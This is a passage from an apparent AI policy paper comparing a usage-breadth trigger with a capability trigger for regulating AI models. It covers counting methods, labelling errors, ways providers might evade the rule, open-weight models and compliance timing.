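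This is a plain count with a minimum, because the effective number of tasks would be too easy to manipulate. If people use an assistant equally for 100 tasks, its effective number is 100. If the provider then adds an automatic email sorter that doubles total use, the effective number falls to 20, although people still delegate all 100 original tasks.

The provider would have to do the counting because only it has the logs, and an auditor would need to repeat the work on a sample using the regulator's own task list. Labelling errors could make a narrow system look general. Suppose ten million people use an assistant only to edit emails, and the classifier wrongly spreads 2% of them over 100 other activities. Each of those activities then appears to have 2,000 users, and the assistant passes the threshold even though people use it for only one kind of task. Requiring 0.1% of users per activity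 would prevent this, but it would also exclude a dangerous task that 9,000 people actually delegate.

API customers also make breadth hard to measure. A hospital's software may send requests from 5,000 nurses through one account, and the provider would count them as a single user. Röttger and colleagues solve the same problem for reach by having whoever runs the software report its users. To measure breadth, the hospital would also have to classify what its nurses asked, which is much more work and means analysing sensitive records.

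**Splitting and relabelling.** A provider whose assistant covers 120 activities could try to avoid a breadth rule by dividing it into separate apps for office work, coding and home life, with 40 activities each. The rule should therefore combine all products that run on the same model. The provider might then give each app a slightly modified version and call it a different model. The Commission already treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. A breadth rule could use a similar test and count versions with smaller changes as the same model.

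Relabelling is easier to prevent. A provider could describe everything its users do as "writing assistance", but this wouldn't help it if the regulator set the list of task categories and the auditor applied it.

A harder problem is that a provider could escape the rule by refusing some requests. An assistant used for 104 activities would need to drop five, and the provider would probably drop the least profitable ones, such as help with benefits forms. People with nobody else to ask would lose that help, while the assistant's riskier uses continued.

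Companies that host an open-weight model could report the tasks their customers give it, and a regulator could combine the reports. But the reports would miss tasks given to copies that people run on their own computers. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts as a substitute because the counts don't show how many people use a model, and they show even less about what people use it for. They also reject surveys, partly because people often don't know which model they are using. A breadth rule would therefore apply mostly to models whose providers can already see how people use them.

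A threshold based on use would delay a provider's duties. Suppose a provider releases a model on 1 January and it passes the threshold in its first quarter. If the provider has a month to report, the auditor a month to check, and the provider three more months to comply, the new duties begin at the end of August. The provider may have replaced the model by then. If the count restarted with each release, a company that replaced its model every six months might never have to comply, so the count would have to carry over to successors.

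With these changes, the rule would work reasonably well for large hosted assistants. It would still miss a clinic's dose calculator and a chatbot used only for conversation, however much harm the chatbot did.

### Triggers before and after release

A capability trigger works before release. For example, if a model breaks into a well-defended test network, a law could require its developer to show a regulator that it has adequate security. The regulator needs no usage data, and the rule works for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. However, the tests may miss an ability.

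Each trigger would miss one of the software company's two models. The engineers' model could fall under the capability trigger before anyone used it, but its ten kinds of task would always be far below the breadth threshold. Tests would probably find no dangerous abilities in the older office assistant because it is too weak to have them. It would fall under the breadth trigger only after it had given landlords and nurses bad answers for months.

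The two triggers should therefore lead to different duties. Before release, a regulator can still decide who gets access to a model and how well the developer must protect it. After release, it makes more sense to require incident reports and checks by specialists in the work people have started to delegate. Those checks shouldn't wait until people use a model for a hundred activities. If 1,000 people begin asking an assistant to calculate drug doses, that task alone is enough reason for a pharmacist to test the assistant.

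A regulator could also decide from usage data when to repeat the earlier tests. If a model tested as harmless in January and by June people were using it with new tools to run laboratory equipment, the January result would no longer be a good guide to what it can do.
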